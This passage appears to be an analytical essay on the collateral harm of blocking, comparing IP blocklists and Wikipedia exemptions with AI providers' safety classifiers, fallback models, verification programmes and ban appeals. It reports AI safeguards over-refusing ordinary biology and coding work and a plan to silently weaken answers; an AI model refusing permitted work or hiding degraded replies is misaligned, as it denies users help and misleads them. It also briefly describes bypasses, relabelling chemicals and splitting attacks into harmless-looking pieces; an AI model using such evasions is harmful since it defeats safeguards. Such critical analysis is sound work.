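AI providers are generally better at telling people what happened. Visitors to a site at a blocked address see only a failed connection, whereas Fable 5 shows users a notice when it falls back. The notice lowers d, because users can look for another source at once. But attackers can also use it to learn which wording failed, which is why Anthropic initially hid its limits on AI development. The notice clearly helps benign users, but it makes the classifier's catch rate harder to maintain.

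### Proportionality

Writers on AI refusals seem to compare them with social media moderation more often than with IP blocks. Like AI models, platforms apply rules at a scale where mistakes are certain. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a shift from treating each post as a matter of one person's right to speak to weighing speech against other interests, which Douek calls proportionality. Platforms also now accept that enforcement carries some probability of error, so the questions become which error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error are preferable.

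The cost formula is one way to answer those questions, but it adds up losses without regard to who bears them. A thousand people who each lose a dollar count the same as one researcher who loses $1,000 of work, and a large enough public benefit can justify any loss to a small group. Lawyers who apply a proportionality test usually also ask whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim. An operator can answer that question without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe, but the answer is only as reliable as the operator's measurements of catch rates.

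Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting individual mistakes isn't enough to govern content moderation, and that regulators should also look at the decisions made before any case arises. For a classifier, those decisions include how wide to make the safety margin. A provider could restore every wrongly blocked request on appeal and still have chosen a margin several times wider than necessary.

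The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took a similar approach to AI models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). It reports that models refused 14% of requests for politically critical material about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. An overall refusal rate would hide this gap. A formula that gave every refusal the same d would also miss some of the harm, because criticism of a repressive government may be especially valuable to people who can't safely publish it themselves.

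## Better detectors and lighter denials

An operator can reduce collateral denial without changing the unit it blocks, either by improving the detector so that fewer innocent people set it off or by making the denial less severe for those who do.

### Merging blocklists without merging their mistakes

A single blocklist misses most abusers. Merging many lists catches more of them, but it also merges the lists' errors. Ramanathan, Mirkovic and Yu, in *BLAG*, described a system that tries to keep the first effect and remove the second. It combines 157 public blocklists, collected over 11 months in 2016, into one list for a particular network:

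1. BLAG gives each address a score for each blocklist. An address now on the list scores 1, and after its removal the score decays towards 0. Old entries still matter because 29% of addresses on an average list returned to it after removal, and 91% of those returns came within 30 days.
2. The network supplies a sample of addresses it believes are legitimate, such as recent visitors that its spam filter and firewall did not stop. BLAG puts them on an extra "misclassification" list with a score of 1.
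3. BLAG predicts which other addresses belong on that extra list, and drops those with a high predicted score.
4. It widens each remaining address to its /24, unless the range contains an address that is known or predicted to be legitimate.

The third step uses the method by which film services predict what a viewer will like. BLAG arranges the scores in a table R, with a row for each address and a column for each list, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to the known scores:

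R ≈ P × Qᵀ.

The values the product gives for the blanks in R are the predictions. In the paper's illustration, a legitimate address has scores of 0, 0.7 and 0.4 on three blocklists. A second address, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, has a similar enough pattern to get a predicted score of 0.84 on the misclassification list, while a third, with 0.1, 0 and 0, gets 0.12. With a cut-off of 0.8, BLAG would drop the second address from its blocklist and keep the third.

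The researchers tested BLAG on 26,000 addresses that had sent spam and 4,000 that had sent legitimate mail to 37 volunteers:

| Method | Spam addresses caught | Legitimate addresses blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single list, chosen in hindsight | 4.7% | 0% |
| All lists merged | 19.4% | 11% |
| BLAG without widening | 19.3% | 1.3% |
| All lists merged, then widened around known visitors | 70.4% | 16.2% |
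| BLAG | 69.7% | 5% |

Without widening, BLAG caught almost exactly as many spammers as the merged lists and blocked about an eighth as many legitimate addresses, so it is the better detector no matter how much harm a spammer does. Widening caught another 50 of every 100 spam addresses and blocked another 3.7 of every 100 legitimate ones. This was a much better tradeoff than that of the wider IPv4 rule in the Facebook data.

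Much of the benefit came from leaving out ranges that contained known visitors. Across this test and two others, widening every entry to its /24 would have blocked between 30.3% and 75.5% of legitimate addresses. Leaving out those ranges cut this to between 4.4% and 13.1%, and the predictions cut it further, to between 0.5% and 5%. Any network that keeps visitor records could identify those ranges. In the spam test, a single day of records brought most of the improvement.

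BLAG did less well against some attacks, catching 56.1% of a set of hijacked devices but only 6.4% of the addresses that attacked a DNS root server. Ramanathan and colleagues also counted addresses instead of people, so a CGNAT address shared by 256 customers counts once. The system protects people who resemble a network's existing visitors. A shop that has just begun selling in Nigeria has no Nigerian customers in its records, so BLAG may not protect its first ones.

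Blocking 5% of legitimate senders would do serious harm on an ordinary day, but the researchers meant BLAG for emergencies, when an attack gets past a network's other defences or overwhelms them. They note that networks normally use blocklists to choose which traffic to inspect more closely, and that even a fairly inaccurate list can do this well.

### A second look at suspicious requests

The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 rely on the same idea. When the first detector finds something suspicious, it "escalates it to a manager", in the words of Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The system works in four steps:

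1. While Claude reads a request and writes its answer, a probe takes the numbers inside the model and computes a weighted sum of them, which estimates how harmful the exchange is. This costs almost nothing, because the model has already produced those numbers.
2. The system smooths the estimate over neighbouring tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so that one odd word can't cut off an answer.
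3. If the estimate passes a threshold, a second classifier examines the exchange. It is a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, trained for this task.
4. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and refuses only if the result is high enough.

The second classifier evaluates the question and the answer together. Anthropic's earlier system evaluated them separately, and testers got past it by telling the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The answers looked harmless without the question.

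Anthropic ran the new system in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so it cleared more than 99% of what the probe escalated.

To see why the second look helps, suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 benign requests and 100 harmful ones. The probe flags 5.5% of the benign requests and 99% of the harmful ones. Of the requests that reach it, the second stage confirms 0.9% of the benign and 96% of the harmful:

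| | Benign | Harmful | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged by the probe | 55,000 | 99 | 0.2% |
| Confirmed by the second stage | 495 | 95 | 16% |

If the probe could refuse requests by itself, it would block 55,000 harmless ones. With the second stage, the provider blocks 495 and loses only four of the harmful requests it would otherwise have caught. In general, the rates of the two stages multiply:

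f = f₁ × f₂ and c = c₁ × c₂,

where f₂ and c₂ are the second stage's rates for the requests that reach it.

The saving depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If the same harmless words triggered both, the second stage would confirm all 55,000 errors. Anthropic found that the probe and the second classifier agreed less about jailbreak attempts than two ordinary classifiers did. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two stages also disagree about harmless questions.

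Anthropic found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than its other classifiers did. The probe has more than half the weight in the final score, so scientists may have benefited less from the new design than the average user did.

Anthropic compared the system with three predecessors. A "serious weakness" here is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

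| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a combined score | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system refused more traffic than the two before it. Anthropic's announcement reports an 87% fall in refusals relative to the original 2025 system, which had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The rate fell 32% relative to the system in the first row of the table, but rose 39% relative to the one in the third. The systems ran on different traffic, so some of these differences may not be due to the classifiers.

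The gain in robustness is uncertain too. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 queries to the final system, and five in 569,000 to the one before it. If the two were equally robust, testers would find an average of 1.7 in the final system, and one or none about 48% of the time. The final system's clear advantage is that it uses less compute, which makes it practical to check everything and reserve the more compute-intensive classifier for a few cases.

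### Changing the rules a classifier learns

A second review corrects errors a classifier makes in applying its rules, but it can't help a student whose question the rules prohibit.

Fable 5's biology classifier blocked almost the whole subject at launch. Anthropic changed the classifier's rules in August 2026. It described permitted uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the rules, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks to another model, Opus 5, fell by about 85%, but Fable 5 still passed professional research to Opus 5.

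Anthropic had tightened its safeguards just before Fable 5 returned in July, adding the classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method but flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

Neither announcement gave outsiders enough information to tell whether the detector had improved. On 30 June, Anthropic published a catch rate of over 99% for one technique, but didn't say how many more benign requests the classifier would flag. In August, it published the fall in fallbacks without a catch rate. A company could produce either result by moving a threshold, without improving the detector.

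In September, Anthropic said some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company also gave a figure of 85% for biology. This is presumably the August reduction again, because Anthropic's system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

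The system card describes a two-stage design like January's, trained with extra weight on long tasks by AI agents. It attributes part of the improvement to the revised rules, which now allow the model to look for flaws in source code.

The card reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" Anthropic's test of harmful cybersecurity requests, meaning they flagged essentially all of them. Anthropic also gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls per task, told it when a request was blocked, and let it go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. These results are the best evidence from any of the three changes that false positives fell without a large loss of protection, but they are limited because Anthropic chose the test and a perfect score can't show how close a classifier is to failing.

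Customers were pushing for fewer interventions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

### Slowing people down

Even the best detector will flag some innocent people, and the operator decides what happens to them. A website can show visitors from a blocklisted IP address a CAPTCHA instead of an error page. This delays most people by a few seconds, but it may shut out someone who can't see the puzzle, and it will shut out harmless programs that collect news or weather data.

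An abuser who solves a CAPTCHA gets the same access as an ordinary visitor. Hired workers and AI can both solve CAPTCHAs in bulk, so the test works like a small fee. At a tenth of a cent per solution, the fee barely affects a spammer who earns a cent from every fake account. It would stop someone who has to guess a million passwords to earn $100, because solving a CAPTCHA for each guess would cost $1,000.

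With greylisting, a mail server responds to a message from an unfamiliar sender with a temporary error. A normal sending server keeps the message and tries again some minutes later, and the receiving server then accepts it. Many programs that send spam don't try again.

The innocent sender usually loses only those minutes, although a login code can expire in that time. A large mail provider may also retry from a different address, which looks like another unfamiliar sender and restarts the wait. A spammer who retries gets the message delivered, but the delay gives blocklist operators time to notice the spam, which is why UCEPROTECT's technical director suggested holding mail from listed networks for two hours.

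A rate limit lets everyone in but restricts how much they can do. In the earlier example, 256 customers behind a CGNAT together send 512 requests a minute to a website that accepts 100 from each address, so about four in five of their requests fail. An abuser with an address to himself can still send 100 a minute, or 144,000 a day, and can multiply that by renting more addresses.

If the website recognises the CGNAT, it could raise the limit to 25,600 requests a minute, or 100 for each customer. The innocent customers would have no trouble, but one abuser among them could use nearly the whole allowance. A rate limit therefore works best when the website can apply it to each account.

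AI companies can slow people down too. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might slow, pause or stop legitimate work. Kelly points out that when a developer runs the model through OpenAI's API, a paused task stops, so the developer gets a full denial even though OpenAI intended a milder one.

### Giving a weaker answer

With fallback, an innocent user loses only the difference in ability between the two models. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 and 22.8% on those Fable 5 handled itself. If the diverted tasks were about as hard as the others, fallback preserved roughly three quarters of Fable 5's usefulness, while a refusal would have preserved none. Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of the full benchmark on its own, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, so the diverted tasks don't seem to have been especially hard.

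The user may also save money. KNTS's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs* reports that Anthropic doesn't charge Fable's prices for requests that a fallback model handles.

With fallback, an abuser gets the older model's answer if that model's own safeguards allow one. Anyone can already choose Opus 4.8 directly, so falling back to it gives the abuser almost nothing new. This is the strongest argument for fallback, but it applies only when the older model is already public.

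An attacker can still combine the two models. Trajectory Labs, a company that tests safeguards, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known attacks. In ten sessions, its testers split the work into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions produced a working attack, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help.

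A model can also answer part of a request. OpenAI introduced this approach, which it calls "safe completions", with GPT-5 in August 2025. Conventional safety training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable, and then to answer fully or refuse. OpenAI instead trains the model to judge its own answer. In simplified form,

reward = helpfulness × safety.

The model gets the most reward by helping as much as it safely can, because a dangerous answer gets none, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little since it doesn't help. If a stage technician asks how much current sets off a particular firework, the model might explain how professionals test a firing circuit and refer the technician to the manufacturer's manual, without giving the figure.

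The technician gets the explanation without the figure. Someone planning to build a bomb gets the same general explanation, and may be able to combine several partial answers into a complete one, as the Trajectory Labs testers did with pieces of code. This approach seems best suited to subjects where the danger lies in a few details, and less suitable where a good general explanation is what a malicious user lacks.

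Deciding where a partial answer should stop is also hard. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a request about illegal drugs and then gave practical detail on something closely related. In one case it wouldn't name a dose for an injection but described how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such answers as failures, even when they discouraged drug use, though a nurse at a needle exchange might well consider them good answers.

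A partial answer also has to be labeled as partial, so that the user can look elsewhere for what is missing. When Anthropic planned to weaken Fable 5's help with AI development without telling users, Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

### Whether a mild penalty invites wider use

The main objection to all of these measures is that operators will apply them to more people because they seem harmless. The break-even formula predicts exactly this. In the earlier example of a spammer who does $20 of damage, a block was worthwhile if at least 4.8% of the users at an address were spammers. Suppose a CAPTCHA costs each user 5 cents instead of 50, and prevents a quarter of the damage instead of half. The break-even share is then

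0.05 / (0.05 + 5) ≈ 1%.

The operator should now act against addresses with up to 100 innocent users per spammer, instead of 20. This is reasonable if the 5-cent figure is right, but each operator counts only the puzzle on its own website. A customer behind a listed CGNAT who visits 50 websites in a day and spends 20 seconds on a puzzle at each loses about 17 minutes.

In Anthropic's two-stage design, a probe flags requests for a second check instead of refusing them outright. Users whose requests pass that check never notice it, so the probe can flag about 110 times as much traffic as the system refuses.

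Fallback is a harder case because the user does lose something. If it harms a benign user a quarter as much as a refusal, as the benchmark suggests, then using it on more than four times as many benign requests does more total harm than refusing the smaller number. Anthropic's earlier classifiers refused a narrow set of questions about weapons, while Fable 5's fallback initially covered most of biology. Anthropic gave other reasons for that breadth, so this doesn't prove that the milder penalty caused it. But a provider may underestimate the total harm, because someone who gets a slightly worse answer is less likely to complain than someone who gets none.

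## Exemptions, expiry and appeals

Even an accurate detector will catch some innocent people, who need a way to escape the penalty even if it is mild. The operator can exempt them from the block, let it expire, or reverse it on appeal.

### Wikipedia's exemption for trusted editors

A Wikipedia administrator can place a soft or hard block on an IP address. A soft block stops only people who haven't logged in. A hard block also stops registered editors, which helps against a vandal who keeps opening accounts.

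In May 2008 Wikipedia introduced an exemption that lets chosen editors edit despite a hard block. According to The Signpost's *IP block exemption* (2008), it was meant mainly for constructive editors who shared an address or range with a vandal, and for people who wanted to edit through Tor, a network that hides users' addresses. Several editors soon received exemptions because they shared a range with a hard-blocked vandal.

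Under Wikipedia's IP block exemption policy, editors in good standing can receive an exemption when an unrelated block disrupts their work. They can apply on their own talk page or through an online request system. Anyone who wants to use a VPN applies to the checkusers, the few volunteers who can see which addresses an account has used. The exemption covers one account, so everyone else at the address stays blocked. Administrators can withdraw it if concerns arise or the editor no longer needs it.

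An exemption from an IP range block lets a known editor keep editing without helping the vandal. But a newcomer has no editing record to show, and can't build one while blocked.

### Verified access to AI models

AI providers now run exemption programmes too. Since October, verified security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of looser cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber, with two levels:

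| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity or business registration, type of work, login security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Also proof of professional testing, staff background checks, control of devices | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
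| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government | The highest-risk authorised testing |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | For individuals: age, identity, paid plan, physical security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval and stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, fewer refusals of authorised attacks |

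Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* lists activities that stay off limits at every level, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent. According to the page, the classifiers may still block permitted work. OpenAI restricts members to systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

An independent defender gets more from Anthropic than from OpenAI. Anthropic's Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's most capable model for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest general model, so a defender can pass every check and still be refused.

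These exemptions can also apply to whole groups. On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access covers every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users. If an organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

Exemptions for biology have come more slowly. By August 2026 Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. By November, vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2 through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites researchers to apply but doesn't give the criteria or list what stays blocked. The cyber programme doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, so a laboratory that needs both exemptions apparently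 has to apply twice.

The same page includes test scores that roughly show how much the exemption helps. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. They are the same underlying model, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The average scientist would hardly notice the difference, but a virologist whose requests all fall in the blocked area could gain far more from the exemption.

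OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires the applicant to prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply, and the research must fit the institution's mission. The organisation also declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Approval lets its staff use OpenAI's mainline models for the activities in its application, such as vaccine development or public-health work. The exemption does not cover other uses, and OpenAI's most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, requires a separate application.

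### People who can't qualify

These checks favour people with established employers. An independent biologist can't apply to OpenAI's biology programme, and neither can a student whose university hasn't joined. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower still, since it accepts only select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

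Individuals can apply for the lower cyber tiers, but a paid plan and a physical security key cost much more relative to income in Nigeria than in Norway. Some people can't qualify because of where they live. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed an organisation's legal and regulatory environment, and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, as possible reasons for refusal. Those risks may be real, but a careful security team can't change its country's laws, so it is in much the same position as an innocent customer in a blocked IP range.

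*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for relying on institutions and proposes a system modelled on banks' "know your customer" checks. An institution would vouch for a researcher's identity, and the AI provider would then monitor the model's answers and the researcher's pattern of use. Universities and companies already vet researchers through hiring, training, and biosafety and ethics review, so the provider could use those checks instead of creating new ones. The institution would also be accountable for misuse.

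The argument works well for a student in a supervised laboratory, and OpenAI's approved uses include supervised scientific education. It works poorly for a researcher who is between jobs or at a university without a biosafety office. It is also weaker for cybersecurity than for biology, because dangerous biology usually needs a laboratory, while one person with a laptop can find a serious software flaw.

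Bug bounty hunters, whom companies pay for reporting flaws, and volunteers who maintain open-source software can apply to Anthropic's cyber programme as individuals. A small testing firm without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been in business for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can show recent work or a client's reference. Providers could go further by letting professional societies vouch for people who have no employer.

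Published figures on these programmes are mostly targets. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days. It now aims to answer Defense Access applicants within two days and Red Team Access applicants within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. Specialized Access has no target. In April, OpenAI planned to expand its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, an earlier programme for organisations that secure critical software, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. These figures do not show how many legitimate applicants fail to gain access.

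A failed check can be hard to contest. Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and told them to reapply, but didn't guarantee they would regain access.

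### Why a block should expire

A block on a dynamic address can start out fair and become unfair without anyone changing it. Suppose that each day there is a one-in-three chance that the provider gives an abuser's address to another customer. The chance that the abuser still has it after t days is

(2/3)^t,

which is 30% after three days and 6% after seven. If every later holder is innocent, the expected effects of blocks of different lengths are:

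| Length of block | Days it affects the abuser | Days it affects someone else |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 day | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 days | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 7 days | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 30 days | 3.0 | 27.0 |

Extending the block from seven days to thirty keeps the abuser out for less than a fifth of a day more, because the abuser has moved to a new, unblocked address. The extension blocks other people for almost 23 days.

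Wikipedia's essay on blocking IP addresses advises administrators to block most addresses for no more than a few hours, because the vandal will probably have moved on by then. Persistent vandalism from one address can justify a block of months or even years, but administrators should almost never block an address indefinitely. Before blocking a large range, they can ask a checkuser to look for innocent editors who use it.

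Even a well-founded block needs an end date. Wikipedia's administrators used to block many proxies indefinitely, and a large proportion of those addresses no longer host a proxy. The essay suggests blocking a proxy for several weeks if it is on a dynamic address, and for up to several years if it is long-lived and on a fixed address.

Blocklists have no common duration, but the public ones that Ramanathan and colleagues studied removed dynamic addresses sooner than other addresses. Short listings have a drawback, because many addresses soon return to a list after removal. That is a good reason to list repeat offenders for longer when an address is fixed and has one user, but when the address is dynamic, the returning abuse may come from a different customer.

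Expiry can also fail at a crowded address. Suppose a list removes an address after seven days without abuse, and each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a new report on any day. With one customer, there is a 99% chance of getting through the first seven days without a new report. With 256 customers behind a CGNAT, it is

0.999^(256 × 7) ≈ 17%.

Each report restarts the expiry period, so the shared address stays listed for about 22 days on average, even though each customer using it behaves as well as the customer who has his own address.

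### A week, or no end date

OpenAI's suspensions for suspicious cyber activity last up to seven days, a very different duration from the one it uses for biology. It tells customers who think a suspension is a mistake to contact support if they need access sooner.

When OpenAI blocks a user's safety identifier over risky biology or chemistry, the block applies to all of that identifier's future GPT-5 requests. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Safety checks* still said that the company "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

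A lasting block on an identifier based on someone's email address is less likely to affect a different person later than a block on an IP address, because the identifier will normally stay with the same person. But without expiry or reversal, a mistaken block is permanent. Even if 99% of these blocks were correct, one in every hundred people blocked would be innocent and have no remedy. The app's developer could give that person a new identifier, but to OpenAI this would look the same as letting an offender open a new account.

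The severity of biological misuse may justify longer blocks than in cybersecurity, but OpenAI should still be able to lift them. If its staff established that a user was innocent, keeping the block would prevent no harm.

In June 2026, OpenAI also described temporary safety checks that could be extended by new activity that looked risky. An account with many recent requests that looked risky could get these extra checks on every request to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. A toxicologist doing ordinary work could therefore keep extending the checks, much as customers behind a CGNAT keep extending a block on their shared address. The penalty was mild, since a request that passed the check still got an answer after a delay.

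### Getting off a blocklist

A person who needs access before a listing expires can ask the list's operator to remove the address. The operator's website will often show why the address is listed and offer a removal form. If the operator agrees, it deletes the entry, and mail servers that look up each sender in the list soon get the new result. Networks that keep their own copy of the list continue to block the address until they update that copy.

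A customer behind a CGNAT has little to put on the removal form, because they can't identify who sent the spam from the shared address or promise that it has stopped. Only their internet provider can do that, and if it does nothing, the address will soon be back on the list. When a blocklist operator has listed a whole network to pressure the provider, a customer's innocence is no ground for removal, because the operator already assumed that most customers were innocent.

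UCEPROTECT sells express removal. But its Level 3 rule, as Linode's customer quoted it, requires abuse within the past seven days, so a network that stops the abuse should fall below the threshold in about a week without paying.

Lewis and Sergeant were right to oppose charges for removal. Payment is a bad reason to delist a network that is still sending spam, and there is no good reason to keep a network listed until someone pays if the spam has stopped. The free route makes the charge easier to defend, since nobody has to pay and a fee may discourage careless requests. But the people most likely to pay are those who urgently need their mail delivered, whether or not they did anything wrong.

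### Appealing to an AI company

A banned Claude user can appeal directly to Anthropic by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's safeguards team then investigates. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold can request a review themselves. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. Banned users on individual plans can still export their data, although the kind of violation may limit what they can get.

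A user who is refused a single answer has fewer options than one who loses an account. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* suggests retrying with a narrower request and leaving out unnecessary technical details. If the system repeatedly blocks clearly benign work, the user can send support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task. Reporting is reasonable for an occasional error, but a researcher who is blocked ten times a day is unlikely to report each one.

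An appeal can also fail when the user may be innocent. In the forum post *Company API account wrongly deactivated over a child-safety flag*, a company complains that OpenAI closed its account even though it had used the model only for chat, search and recommendation features on its website. The company suspects that someone stole its access key, but it lost its appeal. Nobody has confirmed its story, but if it is true, the reviewer could have been right that the account broke the rules and still have punished the victim of a theft.

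### What reversals can't show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it overturns. The percentages below follow from its rounded figures:

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as share of appeals | Reversals as share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
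| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed 3.3% of the bans that users appealed, and 0.12% of all bans. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans. The 3.3% excludes about 1.4 million accounts whose owners never appealed. Innocent people may be more likely to appeal than spammers, which would make 3.3% too high an estimate for all bans, but reviewers may also reject valid appeals, which would make it too low.

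Only bans reversed on appeal count as mistakes in the 0.12% figure. Many innocent users may instead have opened another account, moved to a competitor or never learned that they could appeal. The figure is a minimum only if every reversal corrected a mistake, and some may have been second chances for people who broke the rules.

If only the bans that Anthropic reversed were wrong, there were 1,700 wrongful bans in that half-year. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as Anthropic reversed appealed ones, there were about 47,000. For the first half of 2026, the same two assumptions give 42,000 and 1.2 million.

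The jump in 2026 is also hard to interpret. In Anthropic's figures, bans rose about eightfold from one half-year to the next, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Its detectors may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become better at finding them. The mix of banned accounts may have changed as well. One spammer can open thousands of accounts, and banning them all adds thousands of correct decisions about a single person.

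### Checking a random sample of bans

Anthropic could estimate the rate of wrongful bans by checking some of them at random:

1. Draw 1,000 bans from the whole half-year, whether or not the users appealed.
2. Give each case to two reviewers who took no part in the original decision, and let a third settle disagreements.
3. Calculate p, the share of the sample that they find wrongful.
4. Calculate the margin of error. With a sample of n bans, the 95% range is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

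Suppose the reviewers find 30 wrongful bans among the 1,000. The estimate is 3%, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points.

The true rate would probably be between 1.9% and 4.1%, or about 28,000 to 59,000 of the 1.45 million bans. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point would take about 4,500 cases. These sample sizes would work just as well for 11.4 million bans, because the margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the total.

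If each reviewer needs 20 minutes per case, reviewing 1,000 bans twice takes about 670 hours, or four months of one person's work. This is little work for a company that received 398,000 appeals in half a year.

Reviewers' mistakes would matter most if wrongful bans were rare. Suppose 0.12% of bans are wrongful, but reviewers also wrongly clear 1% of the users who deserved their bans. The audit's estimate would then be about 1.1%, nine times the true rate. Anthropic could measure the reviewers' error rate by including cases whose correct answers it already knows.

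Reviewers would also need to agree on what counts as a wrongful ban, since a ban can be correct under Anthropic's rules even if the person did nothing harmful, as with users in Russia. An audit could report two rates, one for bans that broke the company's own rules and one for bans on people who had done nothing harmful. Outside reviewers would make both rates more credible.

The audit should sample recent bans, because Anthropic lets all banned users delete their accounts, and innocent people who give up and delete theirs would otherwise be missed. Small groups need separate samples. If 1% of banned accounts belong to people writing in Portuguese, a general sample of 1,000 will include only about ten, too few to show whether Anthropic bans them by mistake more often than other users.
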